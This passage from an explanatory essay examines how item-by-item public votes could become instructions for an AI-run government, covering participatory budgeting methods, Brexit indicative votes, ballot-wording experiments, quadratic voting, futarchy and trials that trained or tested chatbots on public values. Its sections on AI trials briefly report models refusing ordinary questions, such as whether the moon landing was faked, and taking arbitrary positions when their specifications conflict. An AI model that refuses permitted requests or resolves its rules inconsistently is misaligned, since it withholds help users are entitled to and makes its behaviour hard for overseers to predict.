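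*Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) treats every dollar of a project as a separate candidate. Suppose a city has $100 to divide between parks and libraries. Three residents want to give parks $70, $50 and $20 respectively, and libraries the rest.

| Dollars | Votes for each dollar |
|---|---|
| Parks, 1st to 20th | 3 |
| Parks, 21st to 50th | 2 |
| Parks, 51st to 70th | 1 |
| Libraries, 1st to 30th | 3 |
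| Libraries, 31st to 50th | 2 |
| Libraries, 51st to 80th | 1 |

The city funds the 100 dollars with the most votes. Fifty dollars have three votes and another 50 have two, so parks and libraries receive $50 each.

This method is provably strategy-proof if people judge a budget by its total distance from their own, meaning that nobody can get a budget closer to their real preference by submitting a false one. If the resident who wanted $70 for parks asked for $100, the additional dollars would have only one vote each, and parks would still get $50. Under averaging, the same exaggeration would raise spending on parks from $46.67 to $56.67.

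This proof assumes that the city can fund any fraction of a project. With the three indivisible projects, each of the 150 dollars has two votes, so the city needs a tie-breaking rule to decide which 50 to leave out. The method keeps spending within the budget, but it can't supply information missing from the ballots.

The authors also ran votes on a digital platform with local governments in the United States. People who had to choose projects within a fixed budget tended to pick less expensive ones than people who could pick a set number regardless of cost. This suggests that a fixed budget makes voters think about cost, as well as limiting the total.

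Some ballots also handle conflicts between projects. *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions* (2023) describes a ballot that shows the cost of each project, and the total budget next to the amount the voter has used so far. The organiser groups the projects and marks some groups as contradictory, and a voter may approve only one project from each of these, such as one of several plans for the same road. This would prevent people from voting for two buildings on one site, but the organiser must recognise every conflict beforehand.

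### Giving each voter a share of the money

Knapsack voting can still result in the whole budget going to the largest group. Suppose 100 residents have a budget of 100, and every project costs 20. Sixty residents live in the east of the city and approve five projects there, while the other 40 approve five in the west. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, all five eastern projects win and the west gets nothing. Issue-by-issue majority voting gives the same result, since no western project has more than 40 percent support.

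The method of equal shares, which the computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron developed, starts by dividing the money equally among the voters, so each voter here receives 1. A project can win only if its supporters' remaining shares can cover its cost. At each step, the method selects the project that requires the smallest maximum payment from any supporter. The 60 eastern residents each pay one-third per eastern project, so they can fund three before their money runs out. The 40 western residents each pay one-half per project and fund two, which brings total spending to 100.

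The method can leave money unspent. In the town with three voters and a budget of 100, each share is 33.3. Voters 1 and 3 pay 25 each for project a and have 8.3 left. Either of them could combine this with voter 2's 33.3, but the total of 41.7 would not cover another project costing 50, so half the budget would remain unspent. Organisers can deal with this by calculating with shares larger than the real budget provides, as long as the winning projects stay within that budget. With shares of 37.5, voter 1 has 12.5 left after paying for project a. Voter 2 can add 37.5 to that and fund project b, so the town spends exactly 100.

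In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau used the method of equal shares to distribute 50,000 francs among residents' proposals. Seventeen of 33 projects won, whereas funding the projects with the most votes until the money ran out would have paid for only seven. Wieliczka in Poland used the method that year to distribute one million złoty. These votes show that a city can run the method and explain it to residents. The number of winners is weaker evidence of success, because a method can raise that number by funding cheap projects instead of expensive ones.

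Equal shares also lets less popular projects win over ones that a majority approves, which supporters of issue-by-issue majority may dislike. In the divided city, two projects with 40 percent approval go ahead while two with 60 percent approval do not. That is easy to justify when people are sharing out money for local improvements, but it would be much harder to justify for a law that applies to everyone, such as a ban on fishing.

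### Why a state budget is harder

Organisers of participatory budgeting usually know the total budget before anyone votes, and residents don't choose the taxes that fund it. A government that puts taxes on the ballot has to estimate how much each would raise. The actual revenue depends on the economy and on how people respond to the taxes, so a combination of spending and taxes that balances on voting day may not balance a year later.

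In principle, knapsack voting can include taxes. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* extends the method to budgets with revenues, deficits and surpluses, and proves that it remains strategy-proof under the same assumption about how people judge budgets. Each voter would submit a complete plan of taxes and spending, which is much closer to what an AI-run government would need than a list of yes-or-no results. But the proof treats the revenue from each tax as known. It also assumes that voters care about the size of the differences between budgets, which isn't true of someone who would accept any budget that kept the local hospital open.

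State budgets also differ from participatory budgeting in what happens to items that lose. If a playground loses a participatory budgeting vote, the city doesn't build it, and residents lose no existing service. A state budget mostly funds things that already exist, such as courts, hospitals and pensions, and most voters would not want to cut these to zero because they had no room left on the ballot. Organisers could let people vote only on changes to existing spending, but they would then have to decide what counts as no change, which is difficult when prices and the number of people entitled to a service are rising.

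Many of these costs also depend on how many people qualify for a benefit. A city that approves a skating rink commits to an agreed price, but Swiss voters approved a payment to every pensioner, however many there turn out to be. A ballot with a running total could have required each voter in 2024 to choose how to fund the first 4.1 billion francs. To cover the 5.4 billion expected in 2040, voters would also have had to decide on taxes for years that nobody could forecast with much confidence.

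## What a yes or no leaves unsaid

The Swiss vote for a thirteenth pension payment did not specify how to pay for it, which was the most contested part of the job. According to premise 5, however, each result is an instruction to the implementing system.

A mandate needs both an instruction and authority, and the result of a vote can lack either. A vote for "better buses" may have authority but gives the government hardly any instruction. A vote to imprison a named person without trial is a clear instruction, but in most democracies no majority has the authority to order it.

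A popular vote works best as an instruction when people approve a complete legal text. If California's Proposition 40 had passed, officials would have had its text to guide them. They could learn much less from its defeat, because the totals did not separate opponents of all wealth taxes from people who would have accepted a lower rate.

### Brexit and the indicative votes

On 23 June 2016, 51.9 percent of voters in the United Kingdom chose to leave the European Union. The ballot paper did not specify what "Leave" meant, as the political scientist Will Jennings points out. The country could leave the EU but stay in its single market, keep only a customs union with it, or leave without any agreement. RAND's *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?* reports that researchers asked people in 2017 to choose among four options and found no obvious winner. The referendum gave the government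 political authority to leave but almost no instruction about how to do it.

After rejecting Prime Minister Theresa May's Brexit deal twice, Members of Parliament held "indicative votes" in March and April 2019 to find out whether any other plan had a majority. The Speaker selected eight of the sixteen motions that MPs submitted for 27 March and four of the eight for 1 April, and all twelve failed. The counts below come from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019) and *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

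| Option | 27 March, for and against | 1 April, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without a deal | 160 to 400 | – |
| "Common Market 2.0" (a close economic partnership) | 188 to 283 | 261 to 282 |
| Join the free trade association EFTA and stay in the European Economic Area | 65 to 377 | – |
| Customs union | 264 to 272 | 273 to 276 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237 to 307 | – |
| Cancel Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184 to 293 | 191 to 292 (a related motion) |
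| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268 to 295 | 280 to 292 |
| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139 to 422 | – |

TheyWorkForYou's *EU Withdrawal and Future Relationship Votes* (2019), a record of how each MP voted, lists the first customs union vote as 265 to 271, which does not change the result.

MPs could support as many options as they liked, as The Spectator explained, so nothing forced them to settle for a second choice. The votes were not binding, and the cabinet abstained on 27 March, according to the BBC's *Speaker announces results of eight Brexit indicative votes*. None of the plans had a majority among the MPs who voted. Separate yes-or-no votes can reject one course of action after another in this way, even when something has to happen. MPs rejected leaving without a deal by 240 votes, but that was the legal default if nothing else was agreed. The margins also varied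 widely, with the customs union losing by only three votes in the second round.

The indicative votes can't show what the public wanted. MPs had party loyalties and tactical reasons to vote no. An MP who hoped for a second referendum might have opposed a customs union to keep the deadlock going.

Pagel's *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit* describes a survey from the same week that asked more than 5,000 members of the public to rank four outcomes: remaining, May's deal, no deal, and a softer Brexit with a customs union, the single market or both. According to the What UK Thinks poll archive (*In order of what you want to happen, how would you rank*), 46 percent put remaining first and 42 percent put it last. Only 14 percent put a softer Brexit first, but just 5 percent put it last.

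A softer Brexit beat each of the other three outcomes head to head, though it only narrowly beat remaining in the EU. Under the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, a softer Brexit went out first and remaining won. If the respondents had instead voted yes to their first choice and no to the rest, all four outcomes would have failed, even though Pagel considered them the only possible outcomes.

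Even Leave voters were divided. In the same survey, 53 percent of them ranked no deal first, according to HuffPost UK's *With No-Deal Now Leavers' Preferred Brexit Outcome*. One AI system acting on the 2016 result might have taken the UK out of the EU without a deal, as the plainest reading of "leave", while another might have looked for a form of exit that more people could tolerate. Neither system could have told from the ballots whether it had chosen correctly.

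### How wording changes the answer

A longer question can say more about the policy, but its wording may also change how people vote. In 2019 Texas began to require the sentence "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE" on every ballot question about borrowing for schools, but not on questions about other local borrowing. Heller and Lyon (2026), in *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment*, compared the two kinds of question across 5,053 votes between 2012 and 2024. They estimate that the sentence reduced the yes vote on school borrowing by 7.5 percentage points and the share of school proposals that passed by 9.1 points. The whole effect came from November elections, when more people vote and the typical voter is younger and less informed. In those elections, the share that passed fell by 22.8 points.

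Heller and Lyon also ran an experiment in which 1,485 Texas adults considered an imaginary school proposal. The official sentence reduced support by 12 points. A version that added the actual cost, $110 a year for a $100,000 home, reduced it by 18.4 points. When the stated cost was $1.10 a year, the sentence had no detectable effect. The official sentence therefore makes people more willing to approve an expensive proposal, and less willing to approve a cheap one, than they would be if they knew the cost. Good wording can improve the instruction, but a system that received only the vote totals could not tell which kind of wording voters had seen.

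Omitting a fact can change support even more than adding a warning. Pennsylvania planned a vote in April 2016 on raising the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The legislature postponed it to November and approved a new question, which asked whether judges should have to retire at 75 and left out the existing limit of 70. A voter could easily have thought the proposal would introduce a retirement age. An experiment that September, reported in Yost's *Ballot Initiatives*, showed registered voters one of three versions at random. Support was 64 percent for the new wording, 45 percent for the original, and 37 percent for a version in everyday language.

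The real votes differed much less. The original question was still on many ballots in April, and 49 percent of those who answered it voted yes, according to WHYY's *A Pa. ballot question’s perplexing election rehearsal*. The new version passed in November with 51.09 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Judicial Retirement Age Amendment (2016)*. Different people voted in the two elections, and some in April may have known that their answers would not count. Yost thinks that by November, news coverage of the dispute over the wording had taught people what the question meant.

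A 2010 mistake in California supports that explanation. Fresno County failed to make court-ordered changes to the wording of two ballot measures, while the rest of the state made them. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015) compares the results. Wording affected the vote on a little-noticed measure about tax revenue, but had no statistically significant effect on a fiercely contested one about global warming. A government that put hundreds of questions to the public every year could not expect a vigorous campaign on each, so most of its instructions would come from little-noticed votes, which wording affects most.

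### Who writes the questions, and what nobody asks

In California the attorney general, an elected politician, writes the title and summary of each measure. State law requires a "true and impartial statement" of the measure's purpose. A column in CalMatters (2020) accused attorneys general, all of them Democrats for the previous two decades, of writing favourable titles for measures their party's leaders liked and unfavourable ones for measures those leaders opposed. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reported that Pennsylvania's legislature rewrote its own question and that opponents sued, calling the change an attempt to hoodwink voters. In 2023 a Texas legislative committee considered extending the tax warning to all local borrowing. The committee noted in its analysis that fewer proposals had passed since the warning appeared.

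An independent office could write fairer questions, but it would still have to decide which ones to ask. In January 2019 the London School of Economics published an article about a poll with three options: remaining, May's deal and no deal (LSE, 2019). May's deal beat each of the others head to head. Pagel's survey two months later added a softer Brexit, which won instead. The added option does not explain the whole difference, because remaining had also overtaken May's deal by then. But the earlier poll could not have detected support for a softer Brexit, because it did not offer one.

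California voters in 2026 could accept or refuse a one-time wealth tax of 5 percent, but they could not choose a rate of 1 percent. When a policy is not put to a vote, it stays in place, and an AI that treated the results as its complete instructions could not tell whether people liked the policy or nobody had yet challenged it. Letting citizens petition for votes helps, as Besley and Coate argue, though it favours causes with enough money or volunteers to collect signatures. If the AI drafted the questions itself, it would influence the instructions it received.

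### Mild majorities and intense minorities

Suppose an island of 100 residents votes on whether to end a ferry service. Sixty hardly use it and would each gain 1 unit of benefit a year from lower taxes. The other 40 need it to reach work and would each lose 3 units. The ferry closes by 60 votes to 40, although the total loss is 120 and the total gain is 60. Deciding each issue by majority vote still produces the fewest disagreements between voters and results, but a lost job and a slightly higher tax bill each count as one disagreement.

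The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the "Problem of Intensity". He thought an intense minority should sometimes prevail over an indifferent majority, but saw no practical way to arrange it, partly because strength of feeling is hard to observe.

Quadratic voting is an attempt to measure how strongly people care about each question. Each person receives the same number of credits to spend across many questions, and casting v votes on one question uses v² credits. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. If the 60 islanders who want to close the ferry cast one vote each and the 40 who need it cast three each, the ferry stays open by 120 votes to 60. Each person who voted to keep it then has 9 fewer credits for other questions, and each person who voted to close it has 1 fewer.

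Because v votes cost v² credits, each additional vote costs more than the last. Suppose a voter values winning at g credits and believes that each vote adds p to the chance of winning. Buying v votes is then worth pgv − v², which is highest when v = pg/2, so someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proved that only a squared price reliably gives victory to the side with more at stake, assuming that all voters agree on p. If every vote cost the same, the people who care most would buy enough to decide everything. If the price rose extremely steeply, everyone would buy one vote, as in an ordinary election.

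Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested a simplified version of quadratic voting with Californians, using four propositions prepared for the 2016 ballot. People could cast one ordinary vote on each proposition, or fewer but heavier votes. The four outcomes were the same as under majority voting. The researchers then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the responses, and a minority won at least one question in about 30 percent of them. Quadratic voting achieved 98 percent of the possible improvement over deciding at random, compared with 94 percent for majority voting, judged by how important people had said each question was. But in 31 percent of the simulations where a minority won, the overall outcome was worse than under majority voting. One reason may be that 40 percent of participants put everything into a single heavy vote, when theory recommended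 this for only 24 percent.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, note that equal credits stop rich people from buying more influence, as they could if votes cost money, but consider collusion the most worrying weakness that remains. Suppose one resident wants six votes for the ferry and another wants six for a clinic. Acting alone, each spends 36 credits. If both cast three votes for the ferry and three for the clinic, the totals are the same but each uses only 18. A party, union or church could organise the same bargain among thousands of members, giving them more power than people who care just as much but belong to no group. The economist Robin Hanson also singles out this problem in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*.

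A secret ballot makes such bargains harder to enforce, since each partner could accept the other's votes and then spend their own credits as they pleased. Lalley and Weyl cite other work by Weyl in which quadratic voting usually survived some collusion with only small losses. But they advise against using it for high-stakes politics until there have been more experiments on a smaller scale.

Quadratic voting would not prevent contradictory results either. If the 100 voters who disagreed about pensions, taxes and borrowing cared equally about all three questions, each voter would buy the same number of votes on every question, and the results would conflict as before.

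### Why some matters are closed to a simple majority

A minority can also run out of voting credits. If its opponents keep proposing to close its schools or ban its festivals, it has to spend its credits defending what it already has, while everyone else spends theirs on improvements. A constitutional right protects people without using up their credits.

Most democracies therefore don't let a simple majority decide certain matters. They either require a larger majority or let courts strike down what voters approve. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) discuss supermajority rules as one of the older answers to the problem that some voters care about an issue much more than others. These rules favor the status quo, so they help a minority keep a freedom it already has but make it harder for a minority to gain a new one.

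Some rights also protect voting itself. If 51 percent of voters could vote to take the ballot away from the other 49 percent, or to jail them for campaigning, later results would no longer show what the public wanted. Taking away their ballots would also end the equality between voters, which is one of the proposal's main attractions.

In November 2008, about 52 percent of California voters approved Proposition 8, which limited marriage to a man and a woman. A federal court ruled in 2010 that it violated the US Constitution, and same-sex weddings resumed in 2013. The voters' instruction was clear, but it lacked legal authority. An AI system given only the vote results would have kept enforcing it, so the system's specification has to include some limits that the votes did not supply, and somebody has to interpret them.

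### Voting on goals instead of policies

Perhaps the problem is asking citizens about policies at all. People may know that they want shorter hospital waits without knowing whether a new wing would provide them. Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes that we "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from national income and adding health, leisure or the environment. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

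The estimate comes from two sets of bets. Suppose welfare is scored from 0 to 100, and traders can buy an asset that will pay $1 per point of the score in ten years. One market cancels all trades if the hospital wing isn't built, and the other cancels them if it is. If the asset sells for $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, traders expect the wing to add four points, and the government builds it.

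Hanson's examples of markets outperforming other forecasters include orange juice futures, which predicted the weather better than official forecasts, and a betting market at Hewlett Packard, which predicted printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. Those bets settled quickly on undisputed facts, but bets on national welfare might not. The prices for welfare with and without a policy can also differ for reasons other than the policy's effect. If governments adopt emergency powers only in a crisis, traders will expect low welfare whenever the powers pass, even if the powers help.

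On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said he would change how democracy gathers information and "leave the value part alone". He does not claim to settle what people should want. But voters' conflicts are over values. Almost everyone would vote yes to good pensions, low taxes and low debt as goals, but they would disagree about how much each should count.

In the example of the 100 voters, a pension rise might add 10 points to national welfare, while the tax rise or new loans needed to pay for it might subtract 8. If taxes or debt count double, that loss becomes 16.

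| Plan | Equal weights | Taxes count double | Debt counts double | Both count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pensions with taxes | +2 | −6 | +2 | −6 |
| Raise pensions with loans | +2 | +2 | −6 | −6 |
| Leave pensions alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each voter supports the weights that make their own plan the sole winner. The 36 who want tax-funded pensions vote to double the weight on debt but not on taxes. The 30 who prefer loans vote to double the weight on taxes but not on debt, and the 34 who want no extra spending vote to double both. Both proposals pass, taxes by 64 votes to 36 and debt by 70 to 30. Under these weights, the best plan is to leave pensions alone, although 66 of the 100 voters wanted to raise them.

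A single score always ranks the plans, so the contradiction has disappeared. But the voters still disagree, and the result under these weights favours 34 of them without anyone having announced that a majority lost. An AI system that took over the forecasting from the markets would use the same weights. Policies can also be included in the score as goals. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson lets the definition of welfare include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a legislature could write its dislike of wealth taxes into the score.

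The computer scientist Ralph Merkle wants to avoid voting on values too. In Merkle's *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), each citizen rates the past year from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best possible. The average is the annual collective welfare, A(i) for year i. A prediction market would choose the laws expected to raise a longer-term measure, D(i):

D(i) = 0.05 × A(i) + 0.95 × D(i + 1)

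The present year gets 5 percent of the weight, the next year 4.75 percent, and so on, which leaves about 36 percent for everything after the first twenty years. Each citizen gives a single rating for their life as a whole, so nobody has to decide how much pensions matter compared with taxes. The ratings also reflect how strongly people feel. If closing the ferry raised 60 islanders' ratings by 0.1 and lowered the other 40 by 0.3, the average would fall by 0.06 and the ferry would stay.

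Merkle's formula still contains weights, and citizens don't vote on them. The 5 percent discount rate sets how much people alive now should give up for people in fifty years, which is one of the hardest questions in climate and pension policy. Averaging treats a step from 0.5 to 0.6 as the same for everyone, and people who always answer 0 or 1 can move the result more than people who answer carefully. In a population of 100, a law that raised 90 people's ratings by 0.1 and lowered the other ten's by 0.8 would increase the average by 0.01, so the market would select it if nothing else protected the ten.

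## Trials that built AI behaviour or automatic action on item-by-item votes

Researchers have trained a chatbot on statements that the public voted on, some organisations let software carry out the results of votes automatically, and a few parties have promised to vote in parliament or on a council as their members decide online. No government has yet let an AI system govern according to a list of vote results.

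### A chatbot trained on public votes

The closest trial to the proposal took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The trial recruited 1,002 adults, matched to the US population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After casting at least 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

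The organisers made many decisions before counting any votes. They excluded people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in pilot studies had been confused, and they wrote 21 statements to start the voting. They then removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated, unclear or technically infeasible, which left 275, about a quarter of the number submitted. One of those removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", on the ground that the model could not do so.

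Participants voted on 34 statements on average, so hardly anyone can have judged the whole list. The votes therefore contain even less information than an ordinary ballot about which combinations of statements people would accept.

The organisers did not use issue-by-issue majority. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

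score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed support from at least 72.3 percent of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but many majorities would have failed this test. Before the organisers removed invalid responses, the groups had 708 and 386 members. At those sizes, a statement supported by 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one would have had 86 percent support overall but a score of only 0.665.

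This rule removed most of the conflicts that a government would have to settle. Anthropic's blog post about the trial, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives two examples of rejected statements. One would have made the AI put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have made it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. A chatbot can manage without a general answer to that question, but a government needs one when it decides whether to build a railway through someone's farm.

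The participants also disagreed with each other much less than voters disagree about taxes. On the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence that a broad public can agree on a chatbot's manners and honesty, but weak evidence about divisive policies.

### From statements to training

The organisers merged statements that expressed similar ideas. For example, they combined three about racism and discrimination into one principle. Otherwise an idea that many people had submitted in different words would have had more influence on the training. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness in training on human ratings, where adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of all the others. But Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion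 better, and was not sure that merging was the right choice.

The team then had to rewrite each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this training method, called Constitutional AI, a grading model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and developers train the chatbot on these choices. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

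About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. Yet the public model refused more political opinion questions. Its answers also matched the views of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, so training a model on rules that people support does not necessarily make its answers reflect their opinions.

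The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models. Anthropic called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The most serious gap for an AI-run government is that the researchers included each principle independently and left "the question of trade-offs up to the model", as Huang and colleagues wrote.

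These results are out of date because they concern small models from 2023. Researchers have since developed better ways to check whether a model follows a written specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a method that divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tests models in long adversarial conversations. Audits against Anthropic's constitution found a violation rate of 1.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with about 15 percent for the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had not specially trained on the document. If a model can follow a long text this closely, the quality of the text matters more.

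### Asking about answers instead of rules

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey ranked answers to particular requests without reading the company's Model Spec. Their rankings matched the Spec best on principles about honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher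 could read explanations from millions of people.

The participants judged each answer in isolation, for instance ranking erotic content without considering how a permissive rule might affect children's safety. OpenAI's staff considered such risks afterwards, including whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The company decided what general rules the participants' judgements supported and whether to adopt them, and it was less willing to change rules with a higher level of authority. It never asked the participants whether they supported the proposed rules.

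Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) deal with conflict more openly in *CoVal*, a second analysis of the same survey. They published the criteria that participants used to say what a good answer should do or avoid. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

Many of these criteria conflict. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Two of the criteria with positive average ratings were that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and that it should include relevant Islamic context. Some of this conflict may come from very few people, because when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. But the full list could not serve as an instruction, since no answer could satisfy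 all of it.

Hitzig and colleagues therefore produced a shorter version. With help from a language model and human reviewers, they merged similar criteria and selected up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For the prompt about polygyny, the short list contains neither of the two conflicting criteria.

They tested both versions with 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching the order of 75 percent of pairs with the full list and 76 percent with the short one. Removing the conflicts therefore barely affected how well the scores predicted the crowd's overall preference.

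This is encouraging for anyone hoping to turn contradictory votes into usable instructions, but the test favoured the short list because it measured success by agreement with the crowd as a whole. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants. If a government used the same procedure, people whose criteria were left out might lose a school or a pension, whereas in this test they lost little more than a chatbot answer they would have liked better.

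### What models do when principles conflict

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines how models behave when a specification still contains conflicts. Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that made it hard to satisfy both values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

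In one scenario, an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas asks whether it should charge poorer communities less. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured lower prices for them, while GPT-4.1 stressed the need for profit.

The researchers put the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A grading model scored every answer on each value from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement on a scenario as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. If six models scored 6 and six scored 3, for example, the disagreement would be 1.5, the level the researchers counted as high. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

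Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. But five of the twelve models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three other language models read the Spec and judged whether each of the five had complied with it. The table shows how often a majority of the judges found a model's answer non-compliant or ambiguous, in samples of 1,000 scenarios.

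| Scenarios | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

As expected, at least one model fails more often when the models give very different answers. The last column is more informative, because if five varied answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found direct contradictions. For example, the Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricts dangerous information. A model cannot fully respect both principles when it receives a risky request with a possible research use.

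The models did not appear to resolve these conflicts by any consistent principle. Zhang and colleagues describe them as "taking arbitrary positions within the trade-off". Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. In one case, a judge approved an answer that pushed back against a request, because the model should act like a conscientious employee under the Spec. Another judge objected that the user had only asked the model to transform a text, which the Spec allows.

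A system that had to govern from the winning combination alone would have less guidance than these models had from the Model Spec. Two systems could govern quite differently while both claiming to follow the same votes, and a third system checking them might not be able to tell which was right.

Several features of the study limit what the percentages show. The researchers deliberately created hard cases, so the figures do not show how often ordinary requests cause conflict. The values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did much of the grading. Differences in training data may also explain some of the disagreement. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow their specifications more consistently, though even a more capable model could not satisfy two contradictory instructions.

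### Changing the voting method

If the results depend heavily on how votes are counted, whoever chooses the method has much of the power. Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested whether the counting method affects the results, using Inclusive.AI, an online platform for discussing and voting on how AI models should behave. In the study, 114 Americans looked at an AI model's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another, and voted on four options for future models.

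The researchers assigned the participants at random to four groups of 26 to 30 people. Two groups used quadratic voting, and two used weighted voting, in which people divided their voting tokens among the options. Within each pair, everybody in one group received the same number of tokens, while in the other group 20 percent of the people received 80 percent of the tokens. The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants gave to each option.

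| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, unequal tokens | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, unequal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43.0% | 32.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Analyse speakers' emotions | 26.0% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15.2% | 21.9% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Keep the current model | 8.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 14.0% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but these figures give that claim little support. The options ranked in the same order in all four groups, and with fewer than 31 people in each, chance could easily explain the differences in percentages. The averages also count each person equally, even in the groups where a few people held most of the tokens, so they show what typical participants wanted, not necessarily what would have won.

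The stronger evidence is about how people felt about the process. Participants worried less about unexpected outcomes when they used quadratic voting or had equal numbers of tokens, and equal tokens also increased their sense of political equality. Some doubted that any developer would act on the results. The experiment ended with the vote, so it cannot show how the results would have changed a model.

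Four improvements to a video description are also an easy test of a voting method. People who want more facts can usually accept more analysis of emotions too, and nobody has to pay for either. The method would probably matter more where a small group has much more at stake than everyone else, as with the island ferry.

### Predicting votes that nobody has cast

Hidalgo proposed software that would predict people's votes, because a government that asked voters about everything would soon exhaust them. Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on the website Brazucracia saw two proposals at a time and chose the one they preferred. The proposals came from a set of 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people, or about 33 each out of 2,211 possible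 pairs.

The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and on personal details such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their personal details alone. The most accurate, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7 percent of the time. An older, smaller model scored 50.8 percent, about the same as a coin toss.

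For comparison, the researchers used a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the bundle rule was right 71 percent of the time and every language model was right at least 80 percent of the time. The bundle rule cannot predict a choice between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models were right in 65 to 77 percent of these cases. This suggests that people's choice of candidate does not reveal all their policy preferences, which supports the argument for unbundling.

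Predictions of individuals' votes are still too inaccurate to replace ballots. If a model were right 77 percent of the time on each of 20 questions, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right for only about one person in 190. Predicted ballots would therefore be a poor guide to which combinations of policies people support.

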